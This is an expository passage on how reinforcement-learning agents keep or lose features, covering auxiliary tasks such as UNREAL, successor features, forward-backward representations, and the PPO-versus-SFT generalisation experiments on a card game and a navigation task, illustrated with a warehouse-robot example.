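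An *auxiliary task* is an extra prediction or control problem that the agent learns with the same encoder it uses to act. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, added three such tasks to A3C, a relative of A2C in which many copies of the agent update the network without waiting for one another. Their agent, UNREAL, minimises one combined loss:

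$$L = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}}$$

The second term is *pixel control*. The program divides the central part of the image into a 20×20 grid of cells, each four pixels wide. For every cell, the network uses Q-learning to estimate how much the agent could make that cell's pixels change over the coming steps. The agent never acts on these 400 policies, which serve only to shape the encoder.

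Pixel control can make a network encode a feature that doesn't affect reward. Suppose a fixed overhead camera films the warehouse, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. The robot has brightness 0.1, grey tiles 0.5 and yellow tiles 0.8. Driving onto a grey tile changes that tile's pixels by 0.4, and driving onto a yellow one changes them by 0.7. The network has to tell the two colours apart to predict these changes, although both tiles lead to the same return.

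The third term, *reward prediction*, trains the network to predict from three successive frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of its training examples lead to a reward. If only one step in 300 brings a reward, such examples appear 150 times as often as they would in ordinary play. This term does not help the network learn floor colour, and it would not determine which of two redundant features the network uses. In CoinRun, for example, the frames just before a reward show both the coin and the end wall.

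The last term, *value replay*, trains the critic again on recent experience from a store of 2,000 steps, which strengthens whatever features the critic needs.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game. They tried many settings of the learning rate and entropy bonus, and averaged the best three runs. UNREAL reached 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for plain A3C, and matched A3C's best performance about ten times faster. It also did well across 57 Atari games. The agents were tested on the kinds of level they trained on, so these scores show faster and better learning but not how well the agents would cope with changed rules.

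Jaderberg and colleagues also compared pixel control with simpler tasks on three maze levels. Reconstructing the whole input image sped up learning at first but led to lower final scores than plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and pixel control, which learns to control those changes, worked best. They suspect that reconstruction makes the network concentrate on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects are rarely in view. Of these tasks, reconstruction would also preserve floor colour most reliably.

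### Predicting the next representation or the last action

Other auxiliary tasks leave the pixels alone and work on the representation itself. In *forward* prediction, the network predicts its next vector from the present one and the action, with a loss such as

$$L_{\text{forward}} = \lVert g(x_t, a_t) - \bar{x}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where $g$ is a small extra network. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would make this loss zero, which is the collapse that also threatens bisimulation methods without reward. A common safeguard is to take the target $\bar{x}_{t+1}$ from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and let no gradient flow through it.

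In *inverse* prediction, which Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also added to DBC, the network predicts which action the agent took, so the encoder has to keep information about what the actions change, such as the robot's position. If the overhead camera shows that the robot has moved one tile east, the network can predict "east" whatever the colour of the tile.

Each task protects different features. The table applies them to the warehouse with the fixed camera.

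| Auxiliary task | Does it need floor colour? | Does it need wall colour? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | Yes | Yes |
| Control the pixels | Yes, if the robot changes yellow and grey tiles by different amounts | No, because the robot never covers a wall |
| Predict the next reward | No | No |
| Predict the next representation | Only if the target vectors already encode it | Only if the target vectors already encode it |
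| Predict the action taken | No | No |

The designer therefore still has to choose a category of features, such as "things the robot can change." This covers more than choosing one feature to vary, but it can still leave out the feature that later matters, as inverse prediction does here.

### The comparison in PPO

Most of the evidence on PPO comes from Garcin and colleagues, who added several objectives to the actor in PPO, PPG and DCPG, a close variant of PPG, and measured the effects on Procgen. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* reports these results for objectives other than advantage prediction:

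| Objective added to the actor | Change in the actor's representation | Return on training and test levels |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Little change | Higher in all three methods |
| Dynamics prediction | More about the action taken; less about the level, the value and the next vector | Tended to rise in PPG and DCPG, but not in PPO |
| MICo | In most cases, the opposite | Generally lower |

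*Data augmentation* trains the network on several versions of each image, for instance shifted or recoloured ones, without adding a new prediction target. It has succeeded on Procgen, but it does not solve the problem of ignored features, because choosing an alteration means choosing what the agent should disregard. If the designer of the warehouse robot recolours the images at random, the robot learns to ignore colour. This helps it in a warehouse with new wall paint but makes it harder to learn that yellow tiles are slippery.

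Dynamics prediction helped only the two methods that train on large, varied batches. Garcin and colleagues propose that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels, and that the kind of information, whether value, dynamics or something else, matters less.

Training a representation to predict dynamics could favor the wrong information. Suppose the representation encodes only which of 200 equally common training levels the agent is in. The level stays the same throughout an episode, so each vector identifies the level encoded in the next, and the mutual information $I(Z;Z')$ between them is $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats. This is high even though the representation contains no information about the agent's position within the level. Garcin and colleagues prove that a representation's information about the level increases with the level-specific part of $I(Z;Z')$, and also with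 the level-specific part of its information about value.

MICo has this problem in a stronger form. Castro and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a cheaper version of the bisimulation metric. It keeps the recursion but replaces the Wasserstein distance, which needs the best pairing of next states, with an average over next states drawn independently:

$$U(s_i, s_j) = |r_i^\pi - r_j^\pi| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(s_i', s_j')\big]$$

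As a training objective, MICo takes pairs of observations from a batch and adjusts the encoder until the distance between their vectors matches the right-hand side. PPO took different numbers of steps to finish the two Ninja levels that open alike except for a black or blue background, so their opening values differed slightly, at 9.76 and 9.51. If the policy is deterministic and reward stays at zero after an episode ends, the rewards from the two levels fall on different steps and never cancel, so the MICo distance is the sum of the two values, about 19.3. The encoder then has to place the two opening screens far apart, although they call for the same action and differ visibly only in their backgrounds.

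This calculation covers a simplified case, but it agrees with the measurement that MICo usually increased the actor's information about levels. Garcin and colleagues advise against objectives that increase this information.

Applying MICo to a separate critic also hurt PPO, because the critic's advantages led the policy to collect different data. Advantage prediction in the actor had no clear effect by itself, but performance rose sharply when the researchers combined it with MICo in the critic. An objective's effect alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect in combination with others.

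### Values for a reward the agent has not met

An agent with an auxiliary task still has to learn new behaviour from new rewards. A different family of methods learns in advance how often each policy will meet certain features, and calculates values from that when the reward arrives. In *successor features*, the designer or a learning algorithm chooses a list of features $\phi$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi^\top w$. The network learns the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy $\pi$. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

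$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t \,\middle|\, s, a\right], \qquad Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The totals $\psi$ depend on how the environment behaves and on the policy, but not on the weights $w$, so when the reward changes, only $w$ has to change.

A warehouse robot has two routes to the bay. The short route takes four steps, and the second and third enter yellow tiles. The long route takes six steps and avoids yellow tiles. The features are a delivery, a step taken and a yellow tile entered, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. On the short route, the delivery comes on the fourth step, so its discounted count is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and the discounted count for yellow tiles is $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$. In training, the reward is 1 for a delivery, $-0.01$ for each step and 0 for a yellow tile, so $w = (1, -0.01, 0)$. The reward for entering a yellow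 tile then changes to $-0.2$, and $w$ becomes $(1, -0.01, -0.2)$.

| Route | Delivery | Steps | Yellow tiles | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.729 | 3.439 | 1.71 | 0.695 | 0.353 |
| Long | 0.590 | 4.686 | 0 | 0.544 | 0.544 |

The better route changes from the short one to the long one without any change to the network's weights. The robot picks the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies, a rule called *generalised policy improvement*. By the same calculation, it would switch to the long route for any penalty above about 0.09.

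This result depended on two conditions. First, the list of features included yellow tiles. If the designer had listed only deliveries and steps, the only features that affected the old reward, the values would have stayed at 0.695 and 0.544 whatever the charge. Second, the robot had already learned the totals for a policy that takes the long route. Without that policy, it could only have estimated the result of taking one unusual step and then returning to its old policy.

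Universal successor features address the second condition by training one network for a range of weights $w$, but the first condition remains. Di Ventura and colleagues call it "the curse of $\phi$", because the choice of features determines in advance which rewards the agent can represent.

### Forward-backward representations

*Forward-backward* (FB) representations try to remove the list. They start from the *successor measure*, which gives the discounted amount of time a policy will spend in each future state, and approximate it by a product of two learned vectors:

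$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s^+) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The forward vector $F$ describes where the agent will go from $s$ after action $a$, and the backward vector $B$ describes the state $s^+$ it might reach. $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. The vector $z$ represents a task, and training uses many random values of $z$ without any real reward.

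When a new reward arrives, the program averages $B(s)\,r(s)$ over stored states to get a task vector $z_r$. The value of an action is then $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. To introduce the penalty for yellow tiles, an engineer would add −0.2 to the old reward of every stored state in which the robot stands on yellow, then compute one average over all stored states. The agent doesn't detect the change itself, so somebody has to supply the new reward for states it has already seen.

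In theory, an exact FB representation gives the best policy for every bounded reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, this requires vectors with at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. Di Ventura and colleagues use a small grid with 104 states and 4 actions, for which the minimum would be 416. With continuous states, no finite number is enough. Zheng and colleagues also prove that if the vectors have fewer entries than required, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

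An FB network, like one trained on reward, must therefore drop some distinctions. It drops those that contribute little to predicting future states, so it will produce a poor policy for a reward that depends on one of them. Di Ventura and colleagues computed the errors of several such methods exactly in their grid. The total errors were comparable but came from different sources, such as a reward that the features could not express or an inaccurate estimate of future states.

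Training is also difficult because the policy $\pi_z$ depends on $F$, while $F$ has to predict what $\pi_z$ will do, so a change in either changes what the other has to learn. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circular dependence with *one-step FB*, which learns the successor measure of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improves on that policy once for each new reward. In simple test problems, its error was about 100,000 times smaller than FB's. Across ten continuous control domains, two of them with image input, its zero-shot performance was 24% higher on average.

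The simpler method can misjudge the long route. If the data came from a robot that almost always took the short route, the method would value the first step of the long route by what that robot did next, which was probably to turn back towards the yellow tiles. Di Ventura and colleagues note more generally that good coverage of states does not guarantee the best policy with this method, though they acknowledge its good results.

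### Changed rules and missing data

None of this covers a change in the rules. When yellow tiles become slippery, the short route no longer ends in a delivery, so the table's totals for that route are wrong and no choice of $w$ corrects them. An engineer who knows about the coating can work around this by penalizing yellow tiles, because the totals for the long route are still correct. The robot then avoids the slippery tiles, but only because a person has expressed the new rule as a reward. Its predictions still don't include slipping.

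Training on several sets of rules doesn't automatically help. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained FB on a grid whose doors and walls moved between episodes without telling the agent. With one layout, most task vectors agreed on the right action. With a mixture of layouts, FB averaged the futures from all of them and learned a policy that was suboptimal in every layout, including those in the training data.

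For example, suppose yellow tiles are slippery in half of the robot's training warehouses, and the robot loses 1 point for a slide and 0.3 for a detour. It would lose an average of 0.5 points across warehouses by crossing a yellow tile, so it always takes the detour and needlessly loses 0.3 points wherever the tiles are safe.

Bobrin and colleagues added a second network that takes a short stretch of movement in the new environment, without rewards, and summarises the environment's rules in a vector $h$. The forward network receives $h$ as an extra input. A further version draws the training task vectors from a region around $h$, so environments with different rules occupy different parts of the space. The two versions earned up to twice the return of the baselines in settings with changing rules, and also worked on held-out layouts and wind directions. The agents had trained on up to 30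 sets of rules, and the guarantee relies on the test situations resembling ones in the data. A robot trained only where yellow was safe would have no examples of sliding from which to learn such a vector.

Data can also be missing because the agent never visited part of its environment. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) train several forward networks and have the agent try the tasks on which the networks' value estimates disagree most. On simulated control tasks, this reached good performance with considerably less data than other exploration methods.

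In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) first had FB collect its own data on a simulated four-legged robot without such guidance, by following random task vectors. The data narrowed towards a small set of movements, zero-shot performance fell and the robot dragged its feet. An extra reward for natural movement stopped the dragging but reduced the variety of movements further, probably because the robot scored well by standing still.

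Hu and colleagues then chose exploration targets in inverse proportion to how often the robot had reached them. With this change and the extra reward, the policies transferred to a physical robot without further training. *BFM-Zero* (2025) had earlier trained an FB model for humanoid robots, using recordings of human motion to guide what the model learned, but few such recordings exist for four-legged robots. In both cases, the designers decided which movements to cover, either by supplying recordings or by choosing which parts of the state to explore.

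### Networks that have features before any reward

A network pretrained on text or images starts reinforcement learning with features it has already learned. A language model trained on text about card games can distinguish a jack from a king because different words follow them. It doesn't need to learn that distinction from reward, so the main question is whether it can still use the distinction after training on reward.

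Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this with a card game. The model sees four cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. In training, J, Q and K all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt always states the current rule. For the hand A, 3, 6, K, the equation 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 works under the training rule. Under the test rule it gives 33, and a correct answer is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

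During training, replacing a jack with a king never changed which equations earned reward. The rule stated in the prompt never changed either, so a model could have ignored it and always counted these cards as 10.

The experiment used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. The model was first trained with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce expert answers. Training then continued from the same starting point with either more SFT or PPO, using equal computation. During PPO, the model received 5 points for a correct equation and between −1 and −3 for various errors. It had up to five attempts at each hand, and a checking program commented on each attempt.

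A second task was navigation from street views. The model turned by compass direction ("east") in training and by relative direction ("left") in the test. One of the printed routes begins with an instruction to turn left to face east. In training, the model needed only "east", so "left" was a redundant feature.

| Task and change at test | Start | After PPO | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text: J, Q, K count as 11, 12, 13 | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
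| Cards as images: same change | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text: relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images: same change | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images: red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images: new routes in nine cities, after training in New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

PPO improved performance after every change, while SFT made it worse. A model trained with PPO only on hands where face cards count as 10 became slightly better at hands where they don't. The opposite happened to the robot that ignored floor colour. Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference, because the model could already tell the cards apart before this training and the prompt included the rule that made the distinction matter.

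The gains vary widely in size. In the text version of the card game, PPO still failed on 85% of the test hands. With the same computation, the improvement was 0.48 percentage points when training allowed one attempt per hand and 5.99 when it allowed ten, so part of what the model learned was probably how to revise a wrong answer. The two navigation rows with relative directions count correct single steps. Working from images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes after the change to relative directions. The last row comes from a benchmark of only 18 routes, and its percentages correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes.

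The image version of the card game is also a less clean test of how the model handles a distinction that is irrelevant to reward, because the model lost 1.5 points whenever it misread the cards. Confusing a jack with a king may therefore have reduced its reward even in training. The penalty may also help explain why PPO improved the model's recognition of cards, which shows that training on reward did more than select among existing features.

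It is less clear why PPO did better. Chu and colleagues tried SFT on more varied examples that included mistakes and the checker's comments, but it still did worse than PPO on the new rule. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) nevertheless looks for the explanation in the training data and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap. It also notes that SFT on answers from a stronger model can match or beat reinforcement learning in some settings.

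In Chu and colleagues' experiments, PPO could not restore performance on a new navigation rule after too much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had made the model overfit. The model got under 1% of steps correct on that rule before PPO, and it kept applying the training rule although the prompt stated a different one. PPO learns from the model's own answers, so when the model always gives the old kind of answer, there are no better ones to reinforce.

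Reinforcement learning can also cause such narrowing by itself. Suppose a pretrained model solves a kind of problem by method A half the time and by method B the other half. In training, A succeeds 95% of the time and B 90%. With the entropy weight of 0.01 that PPO uses on Procgen, the policy that maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus chooses B with probability $1/(1+e^{0.05/0.01}) \approx 0.7\%$. If the rules then change so that only B works, and B always works, the pretrained model would find the answer within five independent attempts 97% of the time, compared with about 3% for the trained model, even if the trained model's representation still contains everything it needs for method B.
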